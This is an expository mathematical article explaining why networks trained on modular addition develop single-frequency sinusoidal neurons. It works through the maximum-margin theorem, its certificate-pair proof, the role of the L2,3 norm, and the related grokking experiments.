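# Maximum margin and implicit bias as explanations of sparse Fourier features in modular addition

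## Modular addition and the sinusoids found in trained networks

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Small neural networks can learn this operation from examples. Researchers usually find that the trained networks' weights follow sine and cosine waves and that each hidden neuron uses a single frequency, although nobody built waves into the design or the data.

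There are two rival explanations. The first is that such weights separate the right answer from the wrong ones by a wider margin than any other weights of the same size, and that training has an *implicit bias* toward wide margins, meaning that it tends to reach wide-margin weights among the many that fit the data. The second is that each neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, and these frequencies compete inside the neuron during training until one outgrows the rest.

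The arithmetic is trivial, which makes the problem a good test case. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways to answer the clock question: count up hour by hour, add and then subtract twelve, remember the answer, or picture a clock and turn its hand. A program could use any of these methods and be correct. The trained networks learn a version of the last one, and they are small enough that we can hope to prove why.

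### The task and the network

Let p be an odd prime. The inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the correct output is c = a + b modulo p. The *full table*, used as training data, lists all p² possible pairs with their sums modulo p. When p = 7, the task is like counting days of the week. If Sunday is 0, then five days after Thursday is 4 + 5 = 9, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, so the answer is Tuesday. The full table for p = 7 has 49 entries.

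Each number enters the network in *one-hot* form, as a list of p entries with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. This encoding does not indicate that 3 lies between 2 and 4, or that 6 is next to 0 modulo 7. Any circular arrangement in the trained weights must come from the table of sums.

Most of the theory concerns a very plain network, which Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, and Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, both analyze. It has two layers of weights with one layer of hidden neurons between them, and no biases (constant terms). Because the inputs are one-hot, the weights from the first input into a neuron are just p numbers u(0), …, u(p−1), and feeding in a selects u(a). The second input selects v(b) in the same way. The neuron adds the two, squares the result and passes it to the p outputs with weights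 w(0), …, w(p−1). With m neurons, the score for candidate answer c is

$$f(a,b)[c] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(u_i(a) + v_i(b)\big)^2\, w_i(c),$$

and the network's answer is the c with the highest score. A common variant replaces the square with the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0.

### Waves on p points

Any list of p numbers is a sum of waves. The *discrete Fourier transform* measures how much of each wave a list x contains:

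$$\hat{x}(k) = \sum_{j=0}^{p-1} x(j)\, e^{-2\pi i jk/p}.$$

The size of $\hat{x}(k)$ gives the strength of the wave that makes k full turns over the p points, and its angle gives the phase, meaning where in its cycle the wave starts. For real numbers it is easier to write the same thing with cosines, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, do when they follow weights through training:

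$$x(j) = \alpha_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k j}{p} + \varphi_k\right).$$

The sum stops halfway because k and p − k describe the same waves. At a whole number j, the angle 2π(p−k)j/p equals 2πj − 2πkj/p, so the cosine is unchanged and the sine only flips its sign. A *frequency* here is an integer k from 1 to (p−1)/2. For p = 7 there are three frequencies, and "frequency 5" is the same as frequency 2. Three amplitudes, three phases and one constant make seven numbers, as many as the list had.

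These are the three cosines for p = 7, rounded to two decimals:

| j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| k = 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| sum | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

As a list of weights, the second row has all its strength at frequency 2. Multiplying the bottom row by 2/7 and adding 1/7 to each entry gives the one-hot list (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so this list contains every frequency at equal strength. Moving the 1 to another position changes the phases but not the strengths. The weights of trained neurons look like the second row. In a *single-frequency neuron*, u, v and w are all sinusoids of the same frequency.

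### How a cosine finds the sum

The columns of the table can also be read as values of a + b − c. Every cosine peaks in column 0, where c is the correct answer. In general, cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) equals 1 only when p divides k(a+b−c). Since p is prime and does not divide k, this happens only when c = a + b modulo p, so one frequency is enough to answer every question correctly.

The margin can be small, though. Changing the frequency k only reorders the columns, so the best wrong answer always scores cos(2π/p). At p = 7 that is 0.62, but at p = 113 it is 0.998, only about 0.0015 below the right answer's score. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with p = 113. Frequency 14 gives 0.998 to a candidate that is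 off by 8, but frequency 35 gives the same candidate −0.990. A candidate that is off by 16 gets 0.994 and 0.961 from these two frequencies, but about −0.65 from frequency 52 (the paper prints −0.56).

With all (p−1)/2 frequencies at equal strength, every wrong answer scores −1/2. For a wrong answer, a + b − c is nonzero mod p, so the p complex waves, including k = 0, sum to zero. The constant wave contributes 1 to that sum and each frequency contributes twice its cosine, so the cosines sum to −1/2. The right answer scores (p−1)/2, so the gap is p/2, or 56.5 at p = 113. Morwani and colleagues give the score for wrong answers as 0, but the error doesn't affect their argument, which only requires all wrong answers to score the same.

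A squaring neuron can produce the required cosine. Write ω for 2πk/p and give the neuron's three sets of weights the phases φ_u, φ_v and φ_w. Squaring u(a) + v(b) yields a cross term 2u(a)v(b), and after multiplication by w(c) this becomes

$$2\cos(\omega a+\varphi_u)\cos(\omega b+\varphi_v)\cos(\omega c+\varphi_w) = \tfrac12\cos\!\big(\omega(a+b-c)+\varphi_u+\varphi_v-\varphi_w\big) + \dots$$

The dots stand for three more cosines, in a+b+c, a−b−c and a−b+c. Under the *phase alignment* condition, φ_u + φ_v = φ_w, the first cosine no longer depends on the phases and peaks exactly at the correct sum. The other three cosines and the terms from u(a)² and v(b)² still depend on the phases, so they cancel when summed over several neurons with the same frequency and well-spread phases, while the first cosine adds up. Gromov gave a complete solution of this kind, with random phases subject only to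 the alignment condition. Its accuracy improves as the network gets wider.

### Margin and scale

The *margin* of a network is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, at the data point where this difference is smallest. A positive margin means the network gets every data point right.

By itself the number says little, because anyone can inflate it by making the weights bigger. A network is *homogeneous of degree ν* if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^ν. For the quadratic network,

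$$\big(c\,u(a)+c\,v(b)\big)^2\, c\,w(d) = c^3 \big(u(a)+v(b)\big)^2 w(d),$$

where d is the candidate answer, so the degree is 3. Doubling the weights multiplies every score, and hence the margin, by eight. The ReLU version has degree 2. To compare networks fairly, one first rescales the weights to norm 1 and then takes the margin. For the quadratic network this *normalized margin* equals the raw margin divided by the cube of the norm. A *maximum-margin solution* is a setting of the weights that makes it as large as possible. Edelman and colleagues put the same idea the other way round: such a solution reaches a given margin with the smallest possible weights.

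Which weights count as smallest can depend on the norm. The usual choice is the *L2 norm*, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Ordinary weight decay penalizes this norm by steadily pulling the weights toward zero during training. The main theorem about quadratic networks uses a different norm.

### What researchers found in trained networks

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network used in language models, instead of the quadratic network. They trained it to add modulo 113 using 30% of the pairs. It fitted those pairs early but failed on the rest until around 10,000 passes through the data, when accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called *grokking*, and the researchers examined the network's inner workings to understand it.

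The embedding weights had appreciable strength at six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113) reproduced 95% of the variation in the scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Together, these results are very strong evidence that the network computes with those five waves.

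Gromov's simpler network, a quadratic two-layer one with p = 97 in the examples he plots, learned the task under plain gradient descent with a squared-error loss and no weight decay or other regularization. Its weights also became periodic. When there were more neurons than frequencies, the same frequency appeared in several neurons with different phases, and φ_u + φ_v − φ_w clustered around 0. The clustering was tighter with AdamW, the optimizer that Nanda and colleagues also used. These trained networks reached full accuracy at smaller widths than networks built from Gromov's formula with random phases, presumably because training can adjust the phases relative to each other.

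Later work has found the same pattern with less noise. He et al. trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on the full addition table for p = 23 and found a single frequency in each neuron. Their network applies the same weights to both inputs, so phase alignment means that a neuron's output phase is twice its input phase, and the plotted phases lie on that line. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the observation to several modular additions at once, for instance one modulo 3 and one modulo 5.

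### A network without waves

Perhaps the networks have no choice, and sinusoids are simply what it takes to add modulo p with squaring neurons. Morwani and colleagues rule this out with a network that memorizes the table. For each pair (a₀, b₀) it has two neurons. In the first, u is one-hot at a₀, v is one-hot at b₀, and w is one quarter of the one-hot list at the correct answer. The second has the same u but the signs of v and w reversed. Let x be 1 if the first input is a₀ and 0 otherwise, and let y do the same for b₀. Together the two neurons add

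$$\tfrac14\big[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\big] = xy$$

to the score of the correct answer. This is 1 when the input is exactly (a₀, b₀) and 0 for every other input, so the pairs of neurons never interfere. With 2p² neurons the network gives the right answer a score of 1 and all wrong answers 0, over the whole table. All its weights are one-hot lists up to sign and scale, so its Fourier spectrum is flat. Nothing in the construction uses addition, either: it would store a table of random entries just as well.

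The memorizing network is a limited example because of its size. At p = 71 it needs 10,082 neurons, while Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500. A weaker argument covers narrower networks. Adding a tiny random amount to every weight in a network of pure sinusoids with a positive margin barely changes the scores and leaves every answer correct, but no neuron has a pure frequency any more. So fitting the table does not require exact sinusoids at any width, though only the memorizing network shows that a solution can be far from sinusoidal.

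The need to generalize also cannot fully explain why networks learn sinusoids. It would be a good reason for Nanda and colleagues' transformer not to memorize, since a memorizing network fails on pairs it has never seen. But He and colleagues trained on the full table, which leaves no unseen pairs, and still got sinusoids. Some property of training must therefore favor them. Morwani and colleagues propose the normalized margin, which is lower for the memorizing network than for the best sinusoidal one.

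### Three questions

Researchers are still discussing how training arrives at these solutions. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear how gradient training selects Fourier circuits, then proposes a mechanism. An explanation can succeed on one part of the problem and fail on another, so it helps to consider the parts separately.

A neuron can carry a mixture of frequencies, and at random initialization it does. Training strongly tends to reduce this mixture to a single frequency, but there are exceptions. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) describes a case in which training a one-neuron network does not lead to a single frequency.

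The number of frequencies a whole network keeps varies across experiments. The 512 neurons in He and colleagues' network covered all 11 frequencies available at p = 23. Nanda and colleagues' main transformer used five of 56, and their other networks trained with weight decay used between two and five. When they replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the count rose to between five and nine. The learning rule seems to matter too. At p = 31, which has 15 frequencies, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that recovering 95% of a network's accuracy took 6.7 frequencies on average after standard training and 9.3 under an alternative rule.

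When Nanda and colleagues repeated their main experiment from four other random starts, no two of the five networks kept the same set of frequencies. One kept 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another kept 40, 44 and 53. No frequency is special in the full addition table, because multiplying every number in the table by the same nonzero t, modulo p, gives another correct addition table with the frequencies rearranged, and a suitable t takes any frequency to any other. Something else must determine which frequencies a network keeps, such as the random initial weights or the particular pairs left out of the training data.

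## The margin argument for single-frequency neurons

The margin account is strongest in explaining why each neuron has only one frequency. Morwani and colleagues (ICLR 2024) proved that if a quadratic network is wide enough and has the largest possible normalized margin, each of its neurons has a single frequency. The proof does not involve training, so it cannot show that training finds weights with this margin.

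### The theorem

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- p is a prime greater than 2. (The argument for single frequencies only uses the fact that p is odd.)
- The data are the full table, all p² pairs with their sums.
- The network is the quadratic one, with no biases and with separate weights u and v for the two inputs. It has at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons.
- The size of the weights is their L2,3 norm.

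The *L2,3 norm* works in two stages. First take the ordinary L2 norm r of each neuron's 3p weights, then combine the neurons by adding up the cubes of these norms:

$$r_i=\sqrt{\|u_i\|^2+\|v_i\|^2+\|w_i\|^2},\qquad \|\theta\|_{2,3}=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i^3\Big)^{1/3},$$

where θ stands for all the weights of the network. The L2 norm of the whole network would have squares and a square root in place of the cubes and the cube root.

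Under these assumptions the largest normalized margin is

$$\gamma^*=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}\,(p-1)},$$

and in any network that reaches it, each neuron has weights

$$u(a)=\lambda\cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi k a}{p}+\varphi_u\big),\quad v(b)=\lambda\cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi k b}{p}+\varphi_v\big),\quad w(c)=\lambda\cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi k c}{p}+\varphi_w\big)$$

with φ_u + φ_v = φ_w, up to whole turns. Within a neuron the three lists of weights share one frequency k and one amplitude λ, though both can differ between neurons. Morwani and colleagues let λ be any real number, but it has to be at least 0. A negative λ reverses the sign of the neuron's output, which amounts to moving φ_w half a turn out of alignment. The theorem adds that every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

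| p | neurons required | largest margin γ* | L2,3 norm needed for a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24 | 0.0171 | 3.9 |
| 23 | 88 | 0.00258 | 7.3 |
| 71 | 280 | 0.00046 | 12.9 |

The margins are small because the weights have norm 1. The network's output grows with the cube of the weight norm, so at p = 71 a norm of about 13 raises the margin from 0.00046 to 1.

The network that memorizes the table has a margin below the maximum. It has two neurons for each pair of inputs, 2p² in all, and each neuron has three nonzero weights. For a fixed neuron norm r, a neuron's output is largest when all three weights have size r/√3, and the two neurons then give the correct answer a combined score of 4(r/√3)³. An L2,3 norm of 1 means that r³ = 1/(2p²), so the margin is 2/(3√3 p²), or about 0.385/p². This is 0.0079 at p = 7, a little under half the maximum, and 0.000076 at p = 71, about a sixth of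 it. Memorizing gets every answer right, but it needs larger weights to reach the same margin, and the ratio of the maximum margin to the memorizing network's margin grows roughly like √p.

The theorem gives an explicit formula only for the quadratic network. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, note that ReLU networks have no such formula, so they use the quadratic one as a reference. They find that the strongest frequency in each trained ReLU neuron matches it closely.

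### Replacing the worst case with an average

The margin is a worst case over pairs, which makes it awkward to optimize because the worst pair can change whenever the weights change. The proof avoids this problem by using averages.

Let g(θ; a, b) be the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score at the pair (a, b), and let h(θ) be the margin, the smallest of these p² numbers. Let q be any distribution over pairs, meaning a list of p² weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1, and write E_q for the average with those weights. A minimum is never larger than an average, so h(θ) ≤ E_q[g(θ)] for every q. Each distribution therefore puts a ceiling on what any network of norm 1 can achieve, namely the largest value of E_q[g(θ)] over all such networks. The *max-min inequality* states this for the best network and the lowest ceiling:

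$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_q[g(\theta)]\;\le\;\min_{q}\,\max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_q[g(\theta)].$$

The left side is the maximum margin, since the distribution that minimizes the average puts all its weight on the pair with the smallest margin. Edelman and colleagues call this inequality the central tool of the proof.

It may help to imagine a game. One player picks the weights and wants a large margin, while an opponent picks the pairs on which to test the network. A *certificate pair* is an equilibrium of this game: a network θ* and a distribution q* such that no other network has a higher average margin under q*, and no other distribution gives θ* a lower one. If such a pair exists, then for every network θ of norm at most 1,

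$$h(\theta)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[g(\theta)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[g(\theta^*)]\;=\;h(\theta^*).$$

The first step holds because a minimum is at most an average, the second because θ* has the largest average margin under q*, and the last because q* minimizes the average margin of θ*. So θ* has the maximum margin.

The certificate also constrains every other maximum-margin network. Suppose θ has the same margin as θ*. Then both inequalities in the chain are equalities, and θ also maximizes the average margin under q*. So if every network that maximizes this average has single-frequency neurons, every maximum-margin network does too.

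A natural guess for q* is the uniform distribution, which gives each pair the weight 1/p², because the full table is symmetric. Adding one constant to every a, another to every b, and their sum to every answer only rearranges the pairs. Under the uniform distribution, θ* passes the opponent's half of the test if its margin is the same at every pair, because every distribution then gives the same average margin.

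### The maximum over wrong answers

With only two possible answers, the average margin can be split into one contribution per neuron, because the network's scores are sums over neurons. Each neuron can then be optimized separately. But with p answers, the margin depends on the maximum score among the wrong answers, which generally can't be split this way.

In a task with one right answer and two wrong ones, one neuron might score the answers 1, 1 and −1, in that order, and another might score them 1, −1 and 1. Each neuron has a margin of 0, because one wrong answer ties with the right one. Added together, the scores are 2, 0 and 0, so the margin is 2. The combined margin is larger than the sum of the separate margins because the highest-scoring wrong answer differs between the two neurons. Combining different frequencies increases the margin of a modular addition network in the same way.

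Morwani and colleagues replace the highest wrong score by an average of the wrong scores. In general they let the average give more weight to some wrong answers than to others. For modular addition, equal weights are enough, and the *class-weighted margin* is

$$g'(\theta;a,b)=f(a,b)[a+b]-\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{c\neq a+b} f(a,b)[c].$$

This has no maximum in it, so it splits into a sum over neurons. It is also never smaller than g, since the highest of the wrong scores is at least their average. The chain of inequalities gets one more link at each end of the comparison:

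$$h(\theta)\le \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[g(\theta)]\le \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[g'(\theta)]\le \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[g'(\theta^*)]=\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[g(\theta^*)]=h(\theta^*).$$

For the two equalities on the right to hold, θ* must give all the wrong answers the same score at each pair, so that their average equals their maximum. The resulting margin must also be the same at every pair. The remaining steps of the proof are to find the neurons that maximize the average of g′ and to build a network from them in which all wrong answers tie.

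He and colleagues point out that the same average governs the beginning of ordinary training. When the weights are tiny, the network gives each answer a probability close to 1/p. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is then approximately a constant minus a sum over the table. Each term in the sum is the correct score minus the mean of all p scores, which equals (p − 1)/p times the class-weighted margin. Lowering the loss from a small start therefore raises the average of g′, but this doesn't show that the worst-case margin rises.

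### What one neuron contributes

A neuron's output grows with the cube of its norm. If Γ is the largest average class-weighted margin that a neuron of norm 1 can have, a neuron of norm r can contribute at most Γr³, and the whole network at most

$$\Gamma\sum_{i=1}^m r_i^3\;\le\;\Gamma ,$$

because the sum of cubes is at most 1 when the L2,3 norm is. A network reaches this limit exactly when its cubes add up to 1 and each neuron that is switched on points in an optimal direction. What remains is a problem about one neuron.

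Let G be the average class-weighted margin of a neuron with weights u, v and w. Adding a constant to every w(c) raises all p scores equally, which changes no margin but can use up norm. At the optimum, then, the entries of w add up to 0. It follows that the neuron's p scores at any pair also add up to 0, so the wrong scores average −1/(p − 1) times the correct one. The class-weighted margin is therefore p/(p − 1) times the correct score, and averaging over the table gives

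$$G=\frac{1}{p(p-1)}\sum_{a,b}\big(u(a)+v(b)\big)^2\,w(a+b).$$

Expand the square. In the term u(a)²w(a+b), hold a fixed and let b run through all p values. Then a + b also runs through all p values, and since the entries of w add up to 0, the term vanishes. The term v(b)²w(a+b) vanishes for the same reason. Only the cross term survives:

$$G=\frac{2}{p(p-1)}\sum_{a,b}u(a)\,v(b)\,w(a+b).$$

Now write each list as a sum of waves, u(a) = (1/p) Σ_j û(j)e^{2πija/p}, and likewise v with index k and w with index ℓ. Each choice of j, k and ℓ then adds one term to the double sum over a and b:

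$$\frac{S(j+\ell)\,S(k+\ell)}{p^3}\;\hat u(j)\,\hat v(k)\,\hat w(\ell),\qquad\text{where } S(n)=\sum_{x=0}^{p-1}e^{2\pi i n x/p}.$$

Here S(n) is a complex wave summed over all p points. It equals 0, unless the wave is constant, in which case it equals p. So the only terms left are those with j + ℓ = 0 and k + ℓ = 0 modulo p, which means k = j and ℓ = −j. The term with j = 0 drops out as well, because ŵ(0) is the sum of the entries of w. This leaves

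$$G=\frac{2}{p^2(p-1)}\sum_{j\neq 0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j).$$

This formula combines components of u, v and w only when they have the same frequency, because w is evaluated at a + b. If a neuron has frequency 1 in u and frequency 2 in v, that combination contributes nothing, whatever the neuron's output weights are. If some pairs were missing from the table, the sums over a and b would not cancel exactly and different frequencies would mix.

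For real weights, û(−j) is the complex conjugate of û(j), so the terms for j and −j combine into a cosine. With φ_{u,k}, φ_{v,k} and φ_{w,k} for the phases at frequency k,

$$G=\frac{4}{p^2(p-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}|\hat u(k)|\,|\hat v(k)|\,|\hat w(k)|\,\cos\big(\varphi_{u,k}+\varphi_{v,k}-\varphi_{w,k}\big).$$

### Why one frequency beats two

Changing a phase does not change the norm of the weights, so an optimal neuron can have every cosine in this sum equal to 1. That requires φ_u + φ_v = φ_w at each frequency the neuron contains, which is the phase alignment condition.

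The sizes are limited by the norm. Let s_k be the share of the neuron's squared norm that lies at frequency k, counting u, v and w together. For a neuron of norm 1, Plancherel's theorem, which relates the squared size of a list to the squared strengths of its waves, gives

$$|\hat u(k)|^2+|\hat v(k)|^2+|\hat w(k)|^2=\frac{p}{2}\,s_k .$$

By the inequality between the geometric and quadratic means, a product of three nonnegative numbers with a fixed sum of squares is largest when they are equal. Each of the three strengths is then √(p s_k/6), and

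$$G\;\le\;\frac{4}{p^2(p-1)}\Big(\frac{p}{6}\Big)^{3/2}\sum_k s_k^{3/2}\;=\;\gamma^*\sum_k s_k^{3/2}.$$

Single-frequency neurons maximize the margin because of the exponent 3/2. An amplitude is proportional to the square root of its share of the squared norm, and the neuron multiplies three amplitudes together, so its contribution grows with the cube of the amplitude while the squared norm grows only with the square.

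Take p = 7 and a neuron of norm 1. With everything at one frequency, u, v and w are cosines of amplitude √(2/21), about 0.309, and the product of the three amplitudes is 0.0294. If the neuron divides its squared norm evenly between two frequencies, each amplitude falls by a factor of √2 to 0.218. The product for each frequency is then 0.0104, and the two together make 0.0208. The mixed neuron has the same norm and gets only 71% of the result. Other divisions also lose:

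| Shares of the squared norm | Σ s^{3/2} | Largest G at p = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% at one frequency | 1 | 0.0171 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.885 | 0.0152 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.707 | 0.0121 |
| a third at each of the three frequencies | 0.577 | 0.0099 |

To show that no division does better, let s be the largest share. Each term s_k^{3/2} equals s_k√s_k, which is at most s_k√s. Since the shares add up to at most 1, the sum is at most √s, so it reaches 1 only if s = 1, when a single frequency has everything. (Morwani and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality at this step.) The maximum Γ therefore equals γ*, and only single-frequency neurons with aligned phases and equal amplitudes in u, v and w attain it. For a neuron of norm 1, that amplitude is √(2/(3p)).

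If contributions grew only with the square of the amplitude, every division among frequencies would do equally well, and the argument would not favor single frequencies. The preference gets stronger with more factors. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) applies the same reasoning to sums of three numbers, where a neuron multiplies four amplitudes.

The bound √s is also useful for networks that come close to the maximum margin, since no trained network reaches it exactly. If a network has 99% of the maximum margin, the average of √s over its neurons, weighted by the cubes of their norms, is at least 0.99. The same weighted average of s is then at least 0.99², or about 0.98, so nearly all the squared norm of a typical large neuron lies at one frequency. Small neurons can still mix many frequencies because they contribute little to the margin.

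### Eight neurons per frequency

So far the argument gives only an upper bound on the margin. A single optimal neuron cannot perform addition, because its output is w(c) multiplied by a square. The square is never negative, so the neuron ranks the candidate answers in the same order for every input. Its worst-case margin therefore can't be positive, even though its average class-weighted margin is γ*. Completing the certificate requires combining optimal neurons so that the wrong answers tie.

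Fix a frequency k and write cos_k(x) for cos(2πkx/p), and similarly sin_k(x). The angle-addition formulas split the wave that peaks at the correct sum into four products:

$$\begin{aligned}\cos_k(a+b-c)={}&\cos_k(a)\cos_k(b)\cos_k(c)-\sin_k(a)\sin_k(b)\cos_k(c)\\&+\sin_k(a)\cos_k(b)\sin_k(c)+\cos_k(a)\sin_k(b)\sin_k(c).\end{aligned}$$

Two squaring neurons can compute any one of these products by the same cancellation as in the memorizing network:

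$$(x+y)^2z+(x-y)^2(-z)=4xyz.$$

For the first product, one neuron has cos_k for all three lists of weights, and the other has cos_k for u and −cos_k for v and w. The squares x² and y² cancel between them. A sine is a cosine shifted by a quarter turn and a minus sign is a shift by half a turn, so all eight neurons have the required form:

| Product | Phases (φ_u, φ_v, φ_w) of the first neuron | Phases of the second neuron |
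|---|---|---|
| cos cos cos | (0, 0, 0) | (0, π, π) |
| −sin sin cos | (π/2, −π/2, 0) | (π/2, π/2, π) |
| sin cos sin | (−π/2, 0, −π/2) | (−π/2, π, π/2) |
| cos sin sin | (0, −π/2, −π/2) | (0, π/2, π/2) |

In every case the first two phases add up to the third. If all the weights have amplitude λ, the eight neurons together produce exactly 4λ³cos_k(a + b − c). With eight neurons for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, the network has 4(p − 1) neurons, the width stated in the theorem.

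The scores are 4λ³ times the sum of cos_k(a + b − c) over all frequencies. That sum is (p − 1)/2 for the correct answer and −1/2 for every wrong one, as He and colleagues also derive. All wrong answers get the same score and every input pair (a, b) has the same margin, so this network and the uniform distribution form a certificate pair. Every maximum-margin network therefore consists of the optimal neurons found above.

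A direct calculation of the margin confirms the −1/2, against the 0 that Morwani and colleagues print. Give all 4(p − 1) neurons the same norm r. An L2,3 norm of 1 means that r³ = 1/(4(p − 1)), and the amplitude is λ = r√(2/(3p)). The correct answer leads by 4λ³ · p/2, so the margin is

$$2p\,\lambda^3=2p\cdot\frac{1}{4(p-1)}\cdot\Big(\frac{2}{3p}\Big)^{3/2}=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)}=\gamma^* .$$

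If the output for each wrong answer were 0, the correct answer's lead would be only 4λ³ · (p − 1)/2. At p = 7, the margin would then be 0.0147, below the upper bound of 0.0171.

The argument also works with six neurons per frequency instead of eight. For s = 0, 1, …, 5, let neuron s have the phases φ_u = 60s, φ_v = 240s and φ_w = 300s degrees. The phases are aligned, since 60 + 240 = 300. Expanding the square gives cos_k(a + b − c) and eight unwanted kinds of cosine. From one neuron to the next, the phase of each unwanted kind advances by a multiple of 60 degrees between 60 and 300. Each unwanted kind therefore sums to 0 over the six neurons, which leaves 3λ³cos_k(a + b − c). The theorem thus holds for any width of at least 3(p − 1), rather than 4(p − 1). At p = 71, this is 210 neurons instead of 280.

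The construction needs separate weights for the two inputs. In He and colleagues' network, where u and v are the same list, alignment means φ_w = 2φ_u. The term u(a)²w(c) then contains a cosine in 2a − c whose phase is 2φ_u − φ_w = 0 in every neuron, so no choice of phases can cancel it. Even with all frequencies present and the phases well spread, the scores have extra peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b. When a and b differ, the correct answer's lead over these two is half its lead over the other wrong answers. The network still adds correctly, but the wrong answers don't all get the same score, so this certificate does not apply to it.

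### Why the norm has cubes in it

The certifying network spreads its weights over many neurons, so the proof needs a norm under which spreading does not reduce the normalized margin. To compare other norms, we can replace the cubes with a general exponent b, so that the norm is the b-th root of Σr_i^b. The network's average class-weighted margin is still at most γ* times Σr_i³, because the exponent 3 comes from the network's degree of homogeneity, not from the norm.

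If b = 3, the quantity to maximize and the quantity held fixed are the same sum of cubes. Every way of dividing this sum among optimal neurons is equally good, so the phases and frequencies can be chosen freely to give all the wrong answers the same score.

With b = 2, the L2 norm, the squares of the r_i add up to 1, and the sum of their cubes is largest when one neuron has all the norm. But a single neuron ranks the answers in the same order for every input, so no network can reach the ceiling, which is still γ*. At p = 7, the network of 24 equal neurons has r = 1/√24 for each neuron, and its L2-normalized margin is γ*/√24, about 0.0035, against a ceiling of 0.0171. The largest L2 margin lies in this range, but the proof does not determine its value or the weights that attain it. This limitation matters because ordinary weight decay penalizes the L2 norm.

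For b greater than 3, the sum of cubes is largest when all m neurons have equal norms. The eight-neuron construction already has equal norms, so the certificate still works if m is a multiple of 4(p − 1). At other widths, the ties would have to come from some combination of equal-norm neurons that the construction does not supply. Morwani and colleagues remark that one can calculate the best neuron norms for other exponents, but loses the flexibility to build the certifying network.

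The matching exponent depends on the activation. A ReLU network without biases has degree 2, so the corresponding norm is L2. Edelman and colleagues therefore describe L2,3 as the natural norm for quadratic activations, just as L2 is for ReLU.

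## Why the largest margin needs every frequency

Morwani and colleagues also prove that a maximum-margin network uses every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2. A single neuron's average margin doesn't depend on its frequency, so this requirement must come from how neurons combine. A network needs every frequency only when its margin is very close to the maximum. A quadratic network with five of 56 frequencies can have about half of the largest margin.

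### Ties force a spike

At the maximum margin, the inequalities h(θ) ≤ E[g(θ)] ≤ E[g′(θ)] from the certificate argument become equalities. The smallest lead of the correct answer then equals the average lead, so the lead is the same at every pair. The highest wrong score also equals the average wrong score, so all the wrong answers tie. The scores must therefore have the form

$$f(a,b)[c]=F(a,b)+\gamma^*\cdot\mathbf 1[c=a+b],$$

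where the last factor is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. F is the common score of the wrong answers. It can vary from pair to pair but not with c. Plotted over the p candidate answers, the scores are flat except for one spike.

The spike is a one-hot list, so it contains every frequency at equal strength:

$$\mathbf 1[c=a+b]=\frac1p+\frac2p\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos_k(a+b-c).$$

A neuron's output depends on c only through w(c), which is a sinusoid of a single frequency. Adding neurons with frequency 3 therefore cannot produce a wave of frequency 5 in c. If the network lacked a frequency, that wave would be missing from the scores and the wrong answers could not all have the same score, so the largest margin needs every frequency. Morwani and colleagues prove this with a three-dimensional Fourier transform over a, b and c, but a transform over c alone is enough. *Fourier Circuits in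 Neural Networks and Transformers* extends the result to sums of more than two numbers.

### Every frequency has an equal share

The same comparison gives more than the theorem states. Matching the two sides frequency by frequency shows what the neurons of frequency k must produce together:

$$\sum_{i\,:\,\text{frequency }k}\big(u_i(a)+v_i(b)\big)^2w_i(c)=\frac{2\gamma^*}{p}\cos_k(a+b-c)\quad\text{for all }a,b,c.$$

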